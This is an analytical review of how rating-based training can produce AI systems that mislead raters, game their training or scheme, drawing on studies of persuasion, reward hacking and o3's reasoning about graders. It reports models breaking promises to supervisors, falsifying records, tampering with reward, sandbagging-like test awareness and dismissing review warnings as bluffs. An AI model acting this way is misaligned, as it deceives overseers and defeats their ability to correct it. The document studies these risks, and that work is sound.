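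Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and returns counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
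| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so no one could tell from their immediate ratings which one was misleading them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, immediate satisfaction had no detectable correlation with true utility.

The simulation's task was easy, however. Whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the shopper asks, and anyone with the product table could look it up. The simulated result let the rater check a claim, whereas predicting the effect of the bolt email would mean simulating months of engineering. A simulator that could do that would have to predict what nobody on the project can foresee. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator don't harm the chatbot's incentives, because nothing the chatbot says can influence those errors. They are right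 about the incentives, but a system that learns from a wrong simulation still learns the wrong steps. They concede that complex processes with several stages will need more adaptive simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method addresses sycophancy, which is single-step reward hacking, and that feedback based on results can bring back the multi-step kind, as their frozen-model experiment showed. The two results concern different situations. A shop visit ends with a purchase, so the chatbot has no later steps to influence. On a long project, each step affects what people and models do later, and an agent can exploit that. Simulating only the next event, such as the supplier's likely reply, would give the rater some of the benefit and leave the agent less to exploit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

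### How persuasive an unchecked explanation can be

In their first ratings, the shoppers approved of advice they had no way to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), a much larger study, measured how far AI systems can change such people's views. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was human.

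The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. A further eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help the debaters.

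The AI did lose its advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to messages of human length at human typing speed. Its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, which was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the limits. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well ($R^2 = 0.89$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Listeners hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

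For a rater, an explanation with 37 claims would therefore be more convincing than one with 12, with little regard to how many are true. This supports the word limits that Kenton and colleagues needed. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A rater who scores an explanation immediately after reading it does so while the effect is strongest.

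These listeners were giving opinions on policy rather than doing a rater's job, though. They had no opponent in the conversation and were not paid for catching false claims. Some of the AI models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, so a model that persuades by making many claims is not always making false ones. The study shows what happens when people do not check claims, but an engineer with the project files open can check some of them.

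### When a truthful explanation keeps its advantage

How much better the rater has to do depends on what else the system could propose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step with an honest explanation earns 0.8 if it is useful and 0.2 if it is useless. A useless step with one false claim earns 0.8 if she misses the claim and 0 if she catches it. Let $p$ be the chance that she catches it.

If the system has a useful step, honesty earns a higher reward for any $p$ above zero, because the false version earns $0.8(1-p)$, so even a little checking makes training favor honesty. If the system has only a useless step, admitting this earns 0.2 and lying earns $0.8(1-p)$, which is more unless $p$ is above 75%. The risk of dishonesty is therefore greatest on the hardest parts of a project, where the system often has nothing useful to propose.

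A penalty for false claims lowers that threshold. If a caught claim earns $-L$ instead of 0, honesty pays better when

$$p > \frac{0.6}{0.8 + L}$$

Suppose the rater has time to check four claims chosen at random. If the false claim is one of 37, the chance $p$ that she checks it is about 11%, and the penalty has to be about 4.75, nearly six times what the best step earns. If it is one of 12, $p$ is 33% and a penalty of 1 is enough. A critic helps far more, because it can point to the false claim, leaving her only one claim to check. If the critic raises a false objection, she can catch that by checking it too.

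All of this assumes that the rater could check the false claim if she looked at it. The explanation for the bolt email might claim that the data sheet omits the tempering temperature, that the wing still uses steel bolts, and that the supplier will answer before the load test is due. She can check the first two today but not the third. For a claim like that, $p$ is zero, and no penalty makes honesty the better strategy. A critic doesn't help much either, because its reply would be another prediction, and the rater would have to choose the one that sounds better. In the consultancy experiment, the truth had no detectable advantage in sounding better.

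A heavy penalty for false claims can make matters worse, because the system learns to make them where nobody can check. Its explanations would then contain accurate facts about data sheets, followed by confident forecasts that the rater cannot check. She can prevent this by giving no credit for any claim she cannot check. Training would then not favour invented forecasts, but a useful step whose only justification is an honest forecast would score no higher than a useless one.

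## Whether a policy trained to look plausible is gaming its training

An AI system that fills its proposals with confident forecasts nobody can check may have worked out how its raters score steps, or it may not know that ratings exist. The proposals could be identical in both cases, but the two systems may behave very differently once the ratings change or stop.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets two conditions for training gaming. The system has to understand the process that trains it, which he calls situational awareness, and it has to deliberately try to do well on some part of the process that assigns its reward. It might aim at the rater's verdict, at the number that the training software stores, or at getting training to reinforce its current behavior. Carlsmith compares such a system to an engineer who makes widgets but works for good performance reviews.

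Carlsmith takes the idea of gaming training from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in 2022 about AI systems "playing the training game". Her hypothetical system makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its developers, and knowingly disregards what they intend whenever that conflicts with reward. Carlsmith also counts systems that never face such a conflict. By his definition, a system can game its training while proposing only useful steps, as long as its raters reward useful steps.

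He calls the gaming terminal if the system values doing well in training for its own sake, like an engineer who simply loves good reviews. It is instrumental if the system wants good ratings because they help it get something else, like an engineer who wants a raise. He is most concerned about scheming, in which a system games its training to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. Such a system might want high ratings because training changes whatever scores badly, which could alter its goals.

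### One email and four policies

Suppose the aeroplane system again proposes asking the bolt supplier for the tempering temperature of its steel, although the wing now has titanium bolts. The proposal includes a confident paragraph on the crystal structure of steel and a forecast that the answer will save six weeks. The rater, who doesn't know about the titanium, gives it 0.9. At least four policies could have produced this proposal.

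The policy may just have a habit. Proposals with technical paragraphs and precise forecasts scored well in earlier rounds, so training made them more common, and the policy now writes them without a representation of a reader. The small model that learned to answer every mathematics problem with one empty sentence probably acquired a similar habit.

Another policy, the persuader, has learned to try to convince whoever reads its text. It includes the crystal structure because it expects the reader to be impressed, and it would do the same in a letter to a customer. The third policy, the rating-seeker, knows that a rater scores each step and that the score changes the policy, so it writes whatever it expects to score highest. A fourth, the strategist, knows this too, but wants good ratings to get something later, such as still being in charge of the project when the company gives it control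 of purchasing.

The rating-seeker and the strategist both meet Carlsmith's two conditions, though the rating-seeker pursues high ratings as an end and the strategist as a means to something else. The habit meets neither condition, even if the system knows a lot about how developers train AI, because the system doesn't use that knowledge when it writes the email.

The persuader is harder to classify. It isn't gaming its training if it would try to convince any reader, but it has become a rating-seeker if it aims at this reader's verdict because it knows the verdict will go into its training. Carlsmith contrasts training gamers with systems that pursue the thing their training rewards, and admits that the line between this thing and the reward process can blur quickly. It blurs badly here, because if a rater can judge only how convincing a step is, the training in effect rewards being convincing,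 which is what the persuader pursues.

Misleading the rater is not a sign of gaming either. Carlsmith borrows an example in which a rater asks an AI system whether it wants to help humans. The rater will probably prefer a cheerful yes to a long answer saying that the system has wants of some sort and that only some of them would help anyone. If the long answer is true, training penalises honesty, whether or not the system understands why.

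All four policies earn 0.9 for the email, so training on that rating does not favor any one of them. Carlsmith points out that reinforcement learning makes highly rated actions more likely but leaves open which goals, if any, the system acquires.

### How a habit could become an aim

Steven Byrnes, who also doubts that systems trained this way could achieve much, argues that they will learn more than habits. He imagines a system that thinks privately for hours, without access to the outside world, and then prints a proposal for an auditor. Training reinforces whatever thinking led to high scores, and only the proposal, not the thinking behind it, has to make sense to the auditor.

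Good planning and inventing new strategies would both raise the score, but so would predicting in detail how the audit would go for several possible proposals and printing the one that would do best. Suppose the system drafts ten versions of each proposal, and the scores they would receive follow a bell curve. The auditor never sees the nine rejected drafts. Compared with printing a draft at random, the system gains an average of about 1.54 standard deviations if it can predict her scores perfectly, and about 0.77 if its predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with her scores. Even a crude model of the auditor would therefore raise the score.

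Byrnes considers this a narrow and fairly benign form of manipulation, but worries that the skill could carry over to other kinds. He also expects the system to develop aims that reach beyond the next audit. Predicting what an email will lead to helps the system predict what an auditor will think of it, since her beliefs about the future have some connection with the actual future. The system will therefore tend to score well when it expects a good result, and he thinks it will probably come to want such results, which might include the wing passing its load test.

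In ordinary conditions, a system doesn't have to give up any of today's score to pursue a later aim, because steps that serve that aim also score well now. Byrnes accepts that training would correct a system that did give up part of its score. But it would face that tradeoff only in a situation far from anything in training. A capable system might succeed there on its first attempt, and a low score afterwards would come too late to prevent that.

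This second part of the argument depends on the auditor having some foresight. If her scores are unrelated to what happens later, the system only needs to know her tastes to predict them, and predicting the real future won't help. For a rater who judges steps by how they look, Byrnes's reasoning leads more naturally to the persuader or the rating-seeker than to the strategist.

He also assumes that the system does a lot of private thinking in each step. If it did very little, he would stop worrying about sudden betrayal, but he would doubt that it could do much useful work. He would be largely reassured by a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human text, because he would expect it to make only the sorts of plans that people make. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, so this exception covers less than it did in 2023.

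### Less to gain from long plans

Holden Karnofsky, from whom Byrnes got the idea of rating steps beforehand, agreed that a system could still acquire bad aims in this way, but thought this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from a system rewarded in training for pursuing unintended outcomes. When raters score each step in advance, a system gets no extra reward for a plan that succeeds only at later steps. Byrnes accepts this, but he doubts that the method helps much with aims that arise in other ways, and the claim that rewarding outcomes would be worse doesn't reassure him.

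The announcement of MONA also argued that hacking within a single step will more often lead to useless than to dangerous behaviour. The examples from the aeroplane project fit this. The needless email wastes an afternoon at the supplier's office, while the lenient load test and the thin bracket together put a weak part into a wing.

Their reply is convincing about what training rewards, but a strategist can do well under MONA too. As long as good ratings serve its later goal, it gets the same reward at every step as a rating-seeker, so training does not push it to change. MONA removes one way of producing a strategist, which is to reward plans that stretch over many steps, but it doesn't remove a strategist that arises some other way. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training does not encourage.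 In their announcement, they also mention an agent that thinks about its own goals and takes a single step that commits its future selves to pursuing them.

Carlsmith's more general analysis gives some support to each side. He defines an episode as the stretch of time whose consequences training pushes a system to care about. Under MONA that stretch is one step, so wanting the wing to pass its load test months later counts as a goal beyond the episode. Training works against such goals only when they reduce the system's reward within the episode, and it works best before the system understands its situation and can hide them. A very wide range of goals would give a system a reason to score well for now, so training can more easily produce one of them. But a system with a distant goal has to reason from that goal to seeking a good rating, and a system that simply wants good ratings could use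 that thought to earn them.

In November 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed system that understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. He thought training on shorter tasks might lower the risk. That favours Karnofsky's side of the argument, though Carlsmith calls the 25% figure a rough estimate.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on whether small hacks lead to larger ones, and describes an escalation from exploiting surface features such as length to manipulating the evaluator. Denison and colleagues trained assistants in a series of environments that were increasingly open to exploitation. Success at simple forms of gaming made later exploitation more likely, and some models tampered with the reward itself without having been trained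 to do so. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on examples of harmless reward hacking also hacked in new environments and sometimes misbehaved in unrelated ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues linked hacks that models learned in coding environments to later sabotage and pretended alignment.

These studies show that the route exists, but they used examples of hacking or tasks with loopholes, where the system practises treating the score as separate from the task. A system that learns to write technical paragraphs because a well-meaning rater rewards them gets much less of this practice, since as far as anyone can tell from the rating, it is doing the task.

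### Tests that could tell the policies apart

A researcher could change what the system believes about its reader or its rating and see whether the email changes. The table gives my predictions for each policy in its pure form, assuming the reader in the first test is also the rater.

| What the system learns | Habit | Persuader | Rating-seeker | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader dislikes technical paragraphs | No change | Drops the paragraph | Drops the paragraph | Drops the paragraph |
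| Ratings now favour British spelling | No change | No change | Changes its spelling | Changes its spelling |
| An engineer will read the step, but nobody will rate it | No change | Still tries to impress | Has no reason to impress | May pursue its later goal |
| A step that ends its access to the project will get the top rating | No special reaction | No special reaction | Proposes the step | Avoids the step |

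Real systems are probably mixtures, and each test has a flaw. A helpful system might also change its spelling, because it infers that its users would like what the raters like. A system acting from habit might respond to the word "rating" in a prompt only because that word appeared in training. A clever system might recognise the test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

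In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) developed a careful version of the spelling test. They measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and call this dependence reward-seeking.

Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants might make it suspect a test, so the researchers instead trained it further on thousands of invented documents. These included news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, all written as if a certain claim were true. One claim was that the grader prefers one of two equally good ways of building a list in Python. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI systems behaved, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

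When the documents covered only one party's preference, the models assumed that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. To avoid this, they gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and another party $D$, such as the users, prefers the alternative $\neg f$. In the other copy the preferences are reversed. The basic measure is

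$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. If one copy uses the style in 90% of its programs and the other in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with its users would have a negative gap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method usually identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to the original model, which already favoured the grader, and say the training did move it towards users. If they are right, changes in the gap over training are more trustworthy than any single value.

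They then tested four copies of o3 that OpenAI saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences grew as training went on, while the differences in influence among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uneven in the other two.

The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

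| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and it was also much larger late in training in a second test, where the model could falsify records. Neither a fixed habit nor a general wish to sound convincing explains why a late model keeps its word mainly when it believes the grader wants it to. Some of the change in the late model's behaviour may come from how much the documents talk about honesty, since both sets of documents lowered the early model's rate well below where it had started.

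The same method gives some evidence that hacking leads to an interest in the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, so the effect of such training seems to depend heavily on the model.

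### What models write about their graders

The other main evidence is the reasoning that models write out before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI alignment blog, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3's reasoning during the same capability training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, as a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge their character doesn't have.

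Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capability. In the alignment tests, the model wrote that it was probably in such a test in 20.6% of cases, up from 2%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one of the tests metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so the model apparently came to think about graders without much practice at cheating them, perhaps because guessing how someone will judge an answer is a good way to work out what they want. This makes Byrnes's point about modelling the auditor more plausible and suggests that a system can skip the stage of small hacks.

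In one transcript from a scenario about falsifying records, the model wrote that the scoring might use a language model "to evaluate believability". This is close to a rater judging plausibility, but it is a guess from a single example that the researchers picked out. The prompt also pushed the model strongly towards a goal that falsification would serve.

These transcripts are difficult to interpret. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes how Schoen and Nitishinskaya read theirs, and much of the text is jumbled and repeatedly reverses its conclusions. A model can also mention a grader without acting because of one. In the test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the user claims to be one of the model's graders. To separate mentioning the claim from acting on it, a second model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether the first model mentions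 the claim, treats it as a reason to comply, and suspects a trick. These doubts apply less to the changes in behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured, because those changes don't depend on what the model wrote.

A model may also take its grader into account without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues summarise reports by Anthropic on its own models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that some of the reward depended on that representation.

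Metagaming that a model writes down is rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled and in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from OpenAI's recent internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Safety training had mixed effects on o3. In the scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the large fall in metagaming happened because the model acquired better motives or because it stopped writing down the old ones.

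### Removing the rating

Removing the rating should separate the habit and the persuader from the other two, but it is difficult to do convincingly. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compares how a deliberately built model behaves with and without a cue that a monitor is watching. The model seldom wrote that it suspected a test. But when each trained version scored its own transcripts for signs that it was in a test, the monitored cases scored higher. A cue about monitoring therefore changes both the model's belief about whether it is being monitored and its belief about whether it is being tested, and either could cause a difference in behaviour.

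*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on o3. The instructions ask for one kind of number, while a hint in the prompt suggests the scoring rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released one, and it kept doing so when the hint was in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some of those cases it argued that the warning was a bluff.

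The discussion of that test also shows how hard it is to tell terminal gaming from instrumental gaming. One participant argued that only a model close to a pure rating-seeker would follow the hint so openly, since a strategist would avoid giving itself away. A researcher familiar with the o3 work replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that its developers wanted it to follow the hint, and that capability training had given it no reason to expect bad consequences from getting caught. He concluded that "we can't tell what it is", though he doubted that this model was capable enough to steadily pursue a hidden long-term goal.

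The fourth test in the table, which offers a top rating for a step against the system's later interests, ought to help. But he says that almost any question about reward makes this model reason at length about what its testers want it to think they want. Højmark and colleagues' method avoids some of this, but under their definition a rating-seeker and a strategist both count as reward-seeking while someone is grading them.

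### When the grader is a person

The grader the model considered in the main experiments was automatic. Højmark and colleagues' documents described a program that scores code, and o3's training relied heavily on tasks that a program can check. Several versions of o3 searched nearby files for the grading script. When a person judges whether a proposal sounds sensible, there is no script to find, so a system has to infer her preferences from the scores she gives.

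Having raters judge by plausibility could make training gaming less likely. With an automatic test, the answer that passes and the answer that would satisfy a reader often differ, so training rewards knowledge of the test itself. When a rater judges by plausibility, the most convincing email also scores highest. A model that aims only to persuade the reader can write that email without knowing anything about its training, and a model that seeks high ratings and knows everything about its training can hardly do better. Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might rely on what usually satisfies users in ordinary chat but think explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments.

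The advantage returns if the rater has quirks that other readers don't share. A language model that scores millions of steps may favour a particular format or length, and a system that knows which model is judging it can exploit that preference in ways that would impress nobody else. Models will probably do most of the rating on long projects, and the work will be much like the agentic coding tasks in which o3 already thought about its graders.

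A direct test would start with a model trained only on ratings of how promising its steps look. Researchers could give one copy documents in which raters reward short, plain proposals and the project's engineers want detailed ones, and give another copy documents with those preferences swapped. If both copies kept writing the same kind of proposal as before, the training would probably have produced a habit or a general preference for persuasive writing. If each copy followed its raters, the model would be trying to get high ratings.
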